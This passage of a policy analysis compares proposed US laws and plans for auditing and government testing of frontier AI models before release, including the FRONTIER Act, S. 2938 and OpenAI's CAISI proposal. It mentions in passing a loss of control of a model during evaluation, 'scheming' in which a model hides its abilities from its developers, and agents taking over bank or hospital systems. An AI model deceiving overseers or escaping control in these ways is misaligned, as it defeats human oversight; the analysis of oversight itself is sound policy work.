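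Incident reports would partly fill that gap. A frontier developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, and the bill makes no exception for loss of control during an evaluation. The bill would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach if the model involved was above the compute threshold, but only after the breach had begun.

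### How a verifier gets its license

An IVO would assess whether a company's framework, safeguards, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. The assessment would cover internal use as well as public release.

An organization that wants a license must submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check on them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. Nobody could make the second finding if the standard were read literally, because a model's safety depends on what its developer does. An official would probably have to judge the quality of the methods instead.

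The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if, among other grounds, the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or a model it verified falls short of the acceptable level. In the last case, the verifier can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable defect to protect their licenses.

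The developer must give its verifier timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be "narrowly tailored". The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

In return for accepting this supervision, a licensed verifier would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the misconduct was willful. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in public-health emergencies. A verifier that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be found to have committed it.

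The case for giving verifiers immunity is that few organizations would take on this work, and few insurers would cover them, if a single disaster could produce claims worth billions. But the bill does little else to hold verifiers accountable. It bans them from knowingly misrepresenting facts, yet its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. A verifier's main risk would be losing its license, a much smaller loss than the harm it might have helped cause. The immunity does not cover developers.

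### From a critical report to the developer's response

A verifier decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. If it delivered a critical report on 1 March, the bill would require the following steps:

1. On 1 March, the verifier sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It describes any failures and recommends corrections.
2. By 15 March, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
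3. By 22 March, seven days after a reply on the last permitted day, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary the framework, the main findings and the opinion. It also publishes a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

The public would see the original criticism but might never learn whether the verifier found the developer's response adequate, because the bill does not expressly require publication of the later opinion.

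The Under Secretary may also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for example to repeat a verifier's tests or after a substantial modification. The verifier must send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, or that a developer's promise is no longer accurate. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

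Otherwise, the developer can apparently reject the verifier's advice. The bill provides fines for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to respond, but not for declining to make a recommended correction. It also leaves unclear whether a developer may respond that it intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary could change this through regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which the bill doesn't define. Without such a rule, a developer that received an adverse opinion would have to file it but could keep selling the model.

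### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the verifier's test of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk goes by the name "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill prescribes no calculation, but it refers to the probability and magnitude of both, so the most natural reading is a comparison of expected values. If benefit *j* has value B_j and probability q_j, and catastrophe *i* would cost H_i and has probability p_i with the safeguards in place, the developer meets the benchmark when

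Σ q_j B_j > Σ p_i H_i.

To apply this, a verifier would have to list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, estimate how likely each one is, and put deaths and economic gains on the same scale. Suppose a model has $10 billion in expected benefits and could cause one catastrophe, an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use, the deaths would count as a $100 billion loss. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the attack is below 10 percent, so a model with a 9 percent chance of killing 10,000 people would pass.

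If the attack might instead kill a million people, the cost rises to $10 trillion and the break-even probability falls to 0.1 percent. The verifier would then need to know whether the chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200, with no record of past AI catastrophes to base an estimate on. Two careful verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions.

The benefits are hard to estimate too, partly because the bill does not specify what to compare them with. If the company already sells a model nearly as good, the new one might add only $1 billion in benefits, and the break-even probability in the first example would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent. The developer also knows the most about future uses and has an obvious incentive to forecast the benefits optimistically.

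The comparison also favors the model, because it includes all anticipated benefits but only catastrophic risks. It would leave out ordinary fraud, job losses and many small cyberattacks, even if together they did more harm than one catastrophe.

A more serious problem is that the benchmark measures total risk and not how much a further safeguard would reduce it. If the model in the first example had a 5 percent chance of causing the attack, and a $20 million filter would cut that to 0.5 percent, the filter would prevent an expected $4.5 billion in harm. A court applying ordinary negligence principles would very likely expect the company to install it. Under the bill's benchmark, however, the model's benefits already exceed the risk, so the filter is not "necessary" to reach an acceptable level, and the verifier need not recommend it. Congress could correct this by also requiring safeguards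 whose benefits clearly exceed their costs.

The benchmark still has a reasonable purpose. Any usable standard must tolerate some risk, because nobody can prove that a capable model will never contribute to a disaster, and a model that speeds up vaccine research might save more lives than it endangers. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they can measure both in clinical trials, and verifiers have no comparable test for catastrophic risk.

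In practice, verifiers would probably rely on what they can check, such as the quality of the developer's tests, how often its filters fail, and how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These checks would be useful, but a developer facing a critical report could reply, perhaps correctly under the bill's definition, that better filters are irrelevant because its model's benefits are enormous.

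Congress would let each developer choose its own risk thresholds. The developer's verifier would judge them using methods the Under Secretary had approved, but another verifier could use different methods. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act supplies a standard but leaves the measurements to each verifier.

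### A release between two reports

The bill does not make a release depend on a favorable report from a verifier, or on any report. For example, a very large developer could receive a clean assessment on 10 January and release a much more capable model on 1 February. It would publish its own release report that day, but the verifier's next regular report would not be due until July.

A diligent verifier might look at the new model sooner, since its assessment is meant to be continuous and it can ask for access at any time. If it concluded on 20 February that its January finding no longer held, it would have until 27 February to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer's formal response would reach the Under Secretary by 20 March, almost seven weeks after the model went on the market. If the developer had released the weights, anyone could have copied them by then.

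The Under Secretary could narrow this gap through the minimum requirements for assessments, perhaps by requiring verifiers to examine each new model before its planned release. But the bill does not expressly authorize the Under Secretary to forbid a release until the verifier approves, and a developer would have a strong argument that Congress had considered the power to halt a model and limited it to emergency orders.

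The main argument against requiring approval before release is speed. Developers often modify their models, and even a quick exchange over a critical report could take three weeks. If every substantial modification needed approval, a shortage of verifiers could delay both useful products and safety fixes. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, also praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. Verifiers would compete and refine their methods, and the government could revoke a license "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field".

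Flexible methods are an advantage because a test written into a statute in 2027 could be useless by 2029. But Congress could let methods change and still require a report before release, so the need for flexibility isn't a reason to reject a gate. The argument from field experience is also weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary product defects. A series of minor faults will expose a bad elevator inspector, but the first clear proof that a verifier was wrong about biological weapons could be an attack. Near misses may give some earlier warning.

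The delay argument is stronger, though it applies mostly to small updates. Congress could require a favorable report only for a new model or one that crosses a capability threshold. It could also set a deadline after which the developer may release without a report. Either design would address the most important case, where a company releases a far more capable model based on an assessment of its predecessor.

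### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act replaced the frontier-model part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft put its heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills for different committees. Saxena reports that a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees.

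The June draft gave licensed verifiers a wider role than the July bill does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that they would have checked both compliance and adequacy for every large developer. The July bill has unlicensed auditors check compliance and limits adequacy assessments to the top tier. Suppose a company earned $1 billion last year and $2 billion over three years, and spent $6 billion on AI in that time. A licensed verifier would have judged whether its safeguards were adequate under the June draft, but under the July bill an auditor would check only whether it had followed its own framework.

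The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes this removal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, notes that employees could still send confidential incident reports to the Under Secretary through a channel open to the public, but would have no protection from being fired for it. The lack of protection weakens the rest of the bill, since staff may be the only people who know that a release report is misleading.

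Other supporters of audits preferred the new version. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in an endorsement that Capitol Releases carried.

### The dispute over state law

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze and warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures, Broadband Breakfast reports. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

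Section 9 of the July bill is narrower, barring new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

But section 9 of the July bill has no end date, so it would displace state rules until Congress changed the law. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, criticized what Keith calls the bill's three-year preemption provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That provision is from the June draft, and his objection applies more strongly to the July bill.

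The word "new" in section 9 could be disputed in court. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the section, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". Section 9 bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing statutes, but they could easily have said so explicitly.

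Section 9 would also leave some developers with fewer duties than they have now. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue but less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years would count as a large developer under California law but not under the federal bill. If section 9 displaces SB 53, that company would no longer have to publish a framework, and California could not restore the duty.

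The section would also stop states from requiring developers to obtain an outsider's certification or approval as a condition of release, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. It does not clearly cover a rule like SB 1047's bar on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, which involved no outside approval. A state that revived that bar and enforced it in court might be more likely to keep it than California would be to keep its disclosure law. Developers would challenge such a statute, though, and a judge might find that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

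The industry argues that companies should have to follow a single national rule instead of fifty state ones. Schruers said at the panel that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach, and he argued that inconsistent rules weigh most on small businesses. That concern hardly applies to frontier models, because only wealthy companies can train them. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use in assessing section 9.

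Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols. His position is compatible with federal law on the subjects the FRONTIER Act covers, but not with how the Act treats state law.

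### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section description of a revised bill that would replace section 9's ban with floor preemption, leaving stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also widen the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people).

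Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Until she does, readers cannot tell which additional incidents companies would have to report, when the new duties would begin, or whether verifiers would have any power over model releases. The press accounts do not mention a requirement for a favorable report before deployment.

The duties on self-improvement could be important because they cover work done before any release. H.R. 9925 covers that work only indirectly, through the quarterly summaries, incident reports and verifiers' assessments of internal use. If a company let its models design and train their successors, the July bill would not require it to disclose how much of the work people still supervised. Auditing that supervision would also be more concrete than weighing benefits against risks, since an auditor could check who approved each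 training run and what the models did without permission.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than a federal floor. California usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but its revenue test covers some developers that the federal large tier would miss. A court comparing the laws clause by clause could strike down California's deadline and keep its wider coverage, while a court comparing them as a whole would have to decide which difference matters more. The final text could avoid much of this litigation by requiring a separate comparison of each duty.

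Trahan's federal floor should also leave room for a state law requiring a favorable verifier's report before release, since that law would clearly be stricter than H.R. 9925, which has no such requirement. If one large state passed such a law, developers might follow it nationwide rather than delay a release only there. This may help explain why the bill's supporters disagree about floor preemption. Obernolte has not agreed to it, while Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

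## Government testing before release: the Risk Evaluation Act, the 45-day access bill and voluntary review

The FRONTIER Act leaves the checking to private auditors and verifiers paid by the developer. Other proposals would have federal officials examine the model itself before release. Senators have introduced at least three such bills since September 2025, and OpenAI has published its own plan. Under the earliest of these bills, a developer would have to take part in the government's tests but would not have to pass them.

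### The Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and so already has computers for classified work and staff with security clearances. Five senators had already put forward the general idea in 2024, when they proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

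The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but has no revenue or spending test. It covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a frontier model for commerce, so a small company that retrains a downloaded model could face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. The Energy Secretary could propose a wider or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

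Section 4 requires a developer to participate in the program and to give the Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. That may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. These duties begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so officials could ask for material during training. A company that refused would owe a fine even if it never released anything. The FRONTIER Act gives officials no comparable access to unreleased models.

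The bill bars anyone from deploying a frontier model without meeting those two duties. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill has no exception for outside laboratories that evaluate a model, so a company might have to join the program before it could hire a private tester. The minimum penalty for each day of violation is $1 million, which is the FRONTIER Act's maximum, and the bill sets no upper limit.

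The ban on deployment applies only to developers that have not handed over the required material. Section 5 directs the department to "offer" standardized, classified tests, to attack each model as skilled adversaries would, and to give the developer a formal report on the risks. The department may also recommend ways to contain a model, but the bill sets no passing score and has no approval step. If the tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the department would write that in its report, but a developer that had handed over everything required could release the model the next day without breaking this law.

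The bill does not define "participate." The department might argue that a company has not participated until the tests are finished, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. On that reading, officials could delay a release for months without finding the model unsafe. A company would reply that it participates by cooperating, and that Congress would have written an approval step if it had wanted one. The company's reading seems to fit the text better, but a judge might disagree, and few companies would risk a penalty of $1 million a day.

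Descriptions of the bill vary for much the same reason. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says it would force developers to submit models for testing before they can market them, which is correct about submission but may suggest that a model has to pass. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Chemical Facility Security News' commentary on the bill, *Review* (2025), says it gives the department no power to regulate developers and no new money. It still calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosures and fines, and predicts that active regulation would follow.

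The bill's testing program is partly a way of gathering evidence for a stricter law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. It would update the plan every year until the program expired after seven years. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

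### What the Energy Department would test for

The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers far more than catastrophic risk does in the other bills:

- loss of control
- a risk that an adversary of the United States will turn the model into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "scheming behavior", meaning that a model deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities
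- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets
- an attempt at any of these

The list has no threshold for deaths or damage. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this definition covers a customer-service chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200. Other items are too large to test, since running a model in a laboratory for two weeks cannot show how it will affect wages.

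This broad definition does little harm while nothing depends on the result, and it would let the department study problems that a narrower one might miss. But if Congress later turned the list into conditions for a license, almost every existing model would fail.

The bill has seen no action since its referral to the Commerce Committee, according to a June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A broad Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) has sections with the same headings as Hawley's duty to participate and his evaluation program, so the idea may return as part of a larger package.

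### Warner's bills: access by a fixed date

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would instead require developers to hand over a model a set number of days before release. His first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), dates from July. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists it as S. 5061.

The bill would require a company to give the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, a unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access would include the weights and the software needed to run the model, so the agency could run it on its own computers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the company would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests before releasing the model. A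 company that gave access on 1 March could release the model on 22 March, even if the agency had found serious problems or had not started testing.

The bill defines frontier models by capability instead of compute. It covers any model that performs at a high level, or could after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the process for deciding which models qualify. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside it, including experts who work for AI developers, though they could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly benefit.

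This definition can cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. It also leaves a company less certain about its duties, because it must know at least 21 days before release what a model can do, and must consider what others might turn it into. Companies could contest the need to list a model in a new public registry, but the bill does not state whether the 21-day period pauses during the dispute.

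A company that fails to give access would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market without "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA, although nothing else in the bill requires a company to obtain that guidance. A company that gave access on time would seem to owe nothing, but one that did not might keep accruing fines until the NSA chose to issue guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company could not withdraw a model whose weights are already on the internet.

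Access could be useful even without a veto, because the bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, test the model in a secure NSA facility before release. A power company might learn on 5 March that a new model can break into its control system and have two weeks to repair the flaw. The waiting period would then protect people whether or not anyone judged the model to be safe.

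In September Warner introduced a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) and Andy Kim (D-N.J.), according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would reportedly create an AI Safety Board and give federal reviewers access 45 days before release. Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who chairs the Commerce Committee, reportedly blocked it on 29 September.

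The additional 24 days would give testers time to try more kinds of attack and infrastructure operators more time for repairs. But if the period simply expires, as it does in the July bill, the company still decides whether to release the model and can ignore a warning, whether the period lasts 21 days or 45.

Warner explained his preference for early access in a Reuters interview, which The Straits Times published as *'I'm not a doomer'*. He called talk of human extinction "over the top" but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank's or hospital's systems. He thought a bipartisan bill backed by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) was well-intentioned but focused too much on reporting after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident," he said. He hoped Congress would agree on a set of safety protocols by the end of the year, but it had not done so by 4 December. Rep. Roger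 Williams (R-Texas) took the opposing view, telling Reuters that Congress should start by letting the private sector compete and avoid "too much government drama".

### OpenAI's plan: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is more explicit than the Senate bills. It proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and, once the center has enough staff and expertise, require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work and the remaining risk, so the evaluation would assess adequacy as well as capability. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments".

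The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. This is an advantage over S. 2938, which has the department send its report to the developer but requires neither to publish it. If CAISI concluded that a model's biological safeguards failed too often and the company released it anyway, customers, investors and reporters could learn this under OpenAI's plan.

Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

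Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, examined the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan objects most strongly to this deadline, because the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose the law allows 30 days, and CAISI needs 20 days for each model and can test only one at a time. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish one in time, and the other four can go on sale before their tests are finished. A company that expected a bad result could choose to submit its model during a busy week.

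Khan suggests a time-limited extension as one alternative. In the same example, a single 30-day extension would let CAISI finish testing three models instead of one. Two would still be released untested, so Congress would also have to pay for more testers.

OpenAI's plan would partly offset the deadline by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems on government computers unless the systems had gone through a recognized safety evaluation. A company whose model went on sale because CAISI ran out of time might be unable to sell it to the government until someone tested it. That should encourage companies with large federal contracts to cooperate, but it would matter much less to companies that sell mainly to consumers or publish their models' weights.

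OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test that cannot stop its products. But eight days later, as Khan notes, its rival Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do this quickly, but that CAISI would need years to develop testing methods and hire staff. In the meantime, companies might face neither California's disclosure rules nor a working federal test. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI has completed, say, its first ten evaluations.

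### Cantwell's audits and Gottheimer's guidelines

Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that comes closer to requiring a passing result before release. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test them continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards "before releasing covered models".

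The framework would measure companies against a standard written by the government rather than one each company chose for itself. It doesn't settle what would happen if a company failed. A bill based on it could forbid release after a failed audit, or could merely require the company to have obtained an audit by the release date, which would leave it in the same position as S. 2938. The choice may soon matter because Cantwell, who chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, could do so again now that Democrats have won the Senate.

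Her framework resembles what advocacy groups had requested three weeks earlier. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups called for binding government standards and mandatory, independent evaluations. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Most of the testing proposals would not meet this demand because their deadlines depend on release to outsiders.

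The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.), is a much lighter measure than compulsory government review. The sponsors announced it on 9 September, citing the Hugging Face breach. According to WLRN, it would have NIST develop guidelines on how organizations can track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Such guidelines could help a hospital notice an agent that was behaving strangely. They concern the control of agents in use and would not by themselves subject a model to federal testing before its release.

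| Proposal or arrangement | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who examines the model | When the developer gives access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senate bill, in committee | Energy Department | On request, from the start of training |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Senate bill | NSA | At least 21 days before release |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Senate bill, blocked in September | Federal reviewers | 45 days before release |
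| OpenAI's plan | Company proposal | CAISI | Before public release, with a deadline for CAISI |
| Cantwell's framework | Written framework, no bill | Government and independent experts | Continuous testing, with an audit before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| CAISI agreements | In force, voluntary | CAISI | Before public release |

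### Review without a statute

The last two rows describe what the government can do now. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This is more limited than the 30-day review before release that news reports often describe.

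The government would therefore get a model at most 30 days before trusted partners do. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's early access would start no sooner than 2 August. Officials might then have the model for two months before its public release, but the banks would also have it for the second month.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The difference matters less in a voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes 30 days can offer ten or none.

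The order also covers a narrower range of risks than the bills. It directs the agencies to write a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A model that was dangerous only because of its virology capabilities would not qualify. The order does not tell the agencies to recommend safeguards, and it states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

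CAISI's agreements with five developers can cover other risks, but their legal basis is weak because the center "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center and changed its focus in 2025 without needing a vote, and a later secretary could close it. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have made the center permanent and authorized $100 million a year for three years.

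The voluntary accord of 29 September does not fill this gap. Its six signatories have promised to hire external auditors, who might well ask for CAISI's test results, but that promise does not give federal testers access to any model they could not already see.

Voluntary review can still involve considerable pressure. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in the month of the order the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public. A company that saw this might think it unwise to refuse a request for early access. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk, and asked how the administration was carrying out the order (Office of Sen. Mark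 Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### The case for government testers

The best reason to involve the government is that it knows things private testers may not. If a model gives a detailed answer about a component of a nuclear weapon, an Energy Department physicist could tell whether the design would work, but a private laboratory may be unable to because the information needed to check it is classified. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of biological weapons and of cyberattacks on systems whose weaknesses only the NSA knows.

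Khan accepts that these are real advantages but argues that the arrangements they depend on do not yet exist in usable form. CAISI's staff would need clearances, and other agencies would need a way to send them secret material. Putting the tests in the Energy Department or the NSA would reduce the problem, at least for the subjects that each agency knows well.

Government testers are also more independent in that the developer does not pay them. The FRONTIER Act tries to protect its verifiers' independence with rules on financial interests, but a verifier with five possible clients still has reason to keep them happy. Khan points out that the government often uses private assessors when it has too many products to examine itself, but that with about five frontier laboratories, it could probably do the work directly.

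This independence has limits. Most people who can test a frontier model well have worked at a company that builds one, and OpenAI's plan would bring such people into CAISI for temporary tours of duty. A tester might spend a year evaluating models from a company she hoped to join afterwards. Khan notes that the plan has no rules on recusal or on waiting periods before taking such a job. OpenAI would also have CAISI design some of its methods with developers, who could then influence what counts as a dangerous result.

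Supporters add that decisions about catastrophic risk belong to elected governments. OpenAI itself wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Voters seem to care about the subject. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice in November. But it is hard to claim public legitimacy for a test whose results the public cannot see. S. 2938 and the June order both rely on classified testing, and neither requires even a short public statement of what the testers found.

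### Delay, leaks, politics and staff

A fixed access period would probably delay release by less than its full length. A company that already spends four weeks on final checks could let the NSA work during the same weeks, so a 21-day rule would add no delay and a 45-day rule would add 17 days. This works only if the model stays much the same during those weeks. Warner's July bill does not specify which changes would restart the access period. If every modified version counted as a new model, a company that found a dangerous flaw might have to wait three weeks to release the fix. OpenAI's plan handles this better because it calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

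Leaks are a more serious concern. S. 2938 and S. 5061 would both let an agency obtain a model's weights, which may have cost more than $1 billion to produce and which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards. Each additional copy creates another opportunity for theft. Even the NSA has failed to keep its hacking tools secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the agency in 2016, and criminals and foreign governments later used some of them. The Washington Examiner reported that the industry group NetChoice objected to the audits and data sharing in the June discussion draft because they could put trade secrets at risk. That objection is stronger against the two Senate bills, which would give an agency access to the weights, than against the draft, which relied mainly on outside verifiers.

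Congress could reduce this risk without giving up the tests. Officials can run most tests through a secure connection while the weights stay with the developer. They need deeper access for some work, such as checking whether retraining would remove the safeguards, but they could do that on the company's premises. The draft SAFE AI Act, which provides for on-site evaluators, is closer to this approach. S. 2938 lets officials ask for almost everything, so it is strange that it includes no specific rules for protecting what a developer hands over.

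The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps defend American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful for both. If the agency discovered such flaws during a test, it might prefer to keep some secret for its own operations. Warner's bill reduces this problem by letting infrastructure operators run tests themselves. Putting a civilian agency in charge, with the NSA advising, would reduce it further.

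Politicization is hard to rule out after the events of June. An administration could use a secret test to delay a company it disliked, or approve a friend's model without proper scrutiny. A law that requires only participation gives officials less power to abuse than a license would, provided Congress defines "participate" and sets a deadline. It could also improve on the present arrangement, in which companies have no statutory timetable and, according to the senators' letter, no clear standard. Opponents of regulation who worry about arbitrary government have at least as much reason to worry about the present arrangement as about S. 2938.

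The shortage of staff may be the hardest problem to solve. S. 2938 would create a demanding program within 90 days but give it no new money. Khan expects that even if CAISI had $100 million a year, its main difficulty would be hiring experts, because companies can pay them far more. Computing power would be less of a constraint, since testing a model takes much less of it than training one. The special hiring powers that OpenAI recommends would let CAISI recruit faster but not fully close the pay gap.

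Congress also has to decide whether the public or the company should bear the burden when testers are late. OpenAI's plan would let the model go on sale untested, which puts the risk on the public, while the broad reading of S. 2938 would make the company wait with no end date. A fairer rule would give testers one short extension, and only if a model's early results had raised a specific concern. A backlog would then not delay companies whose models raised no such concern.

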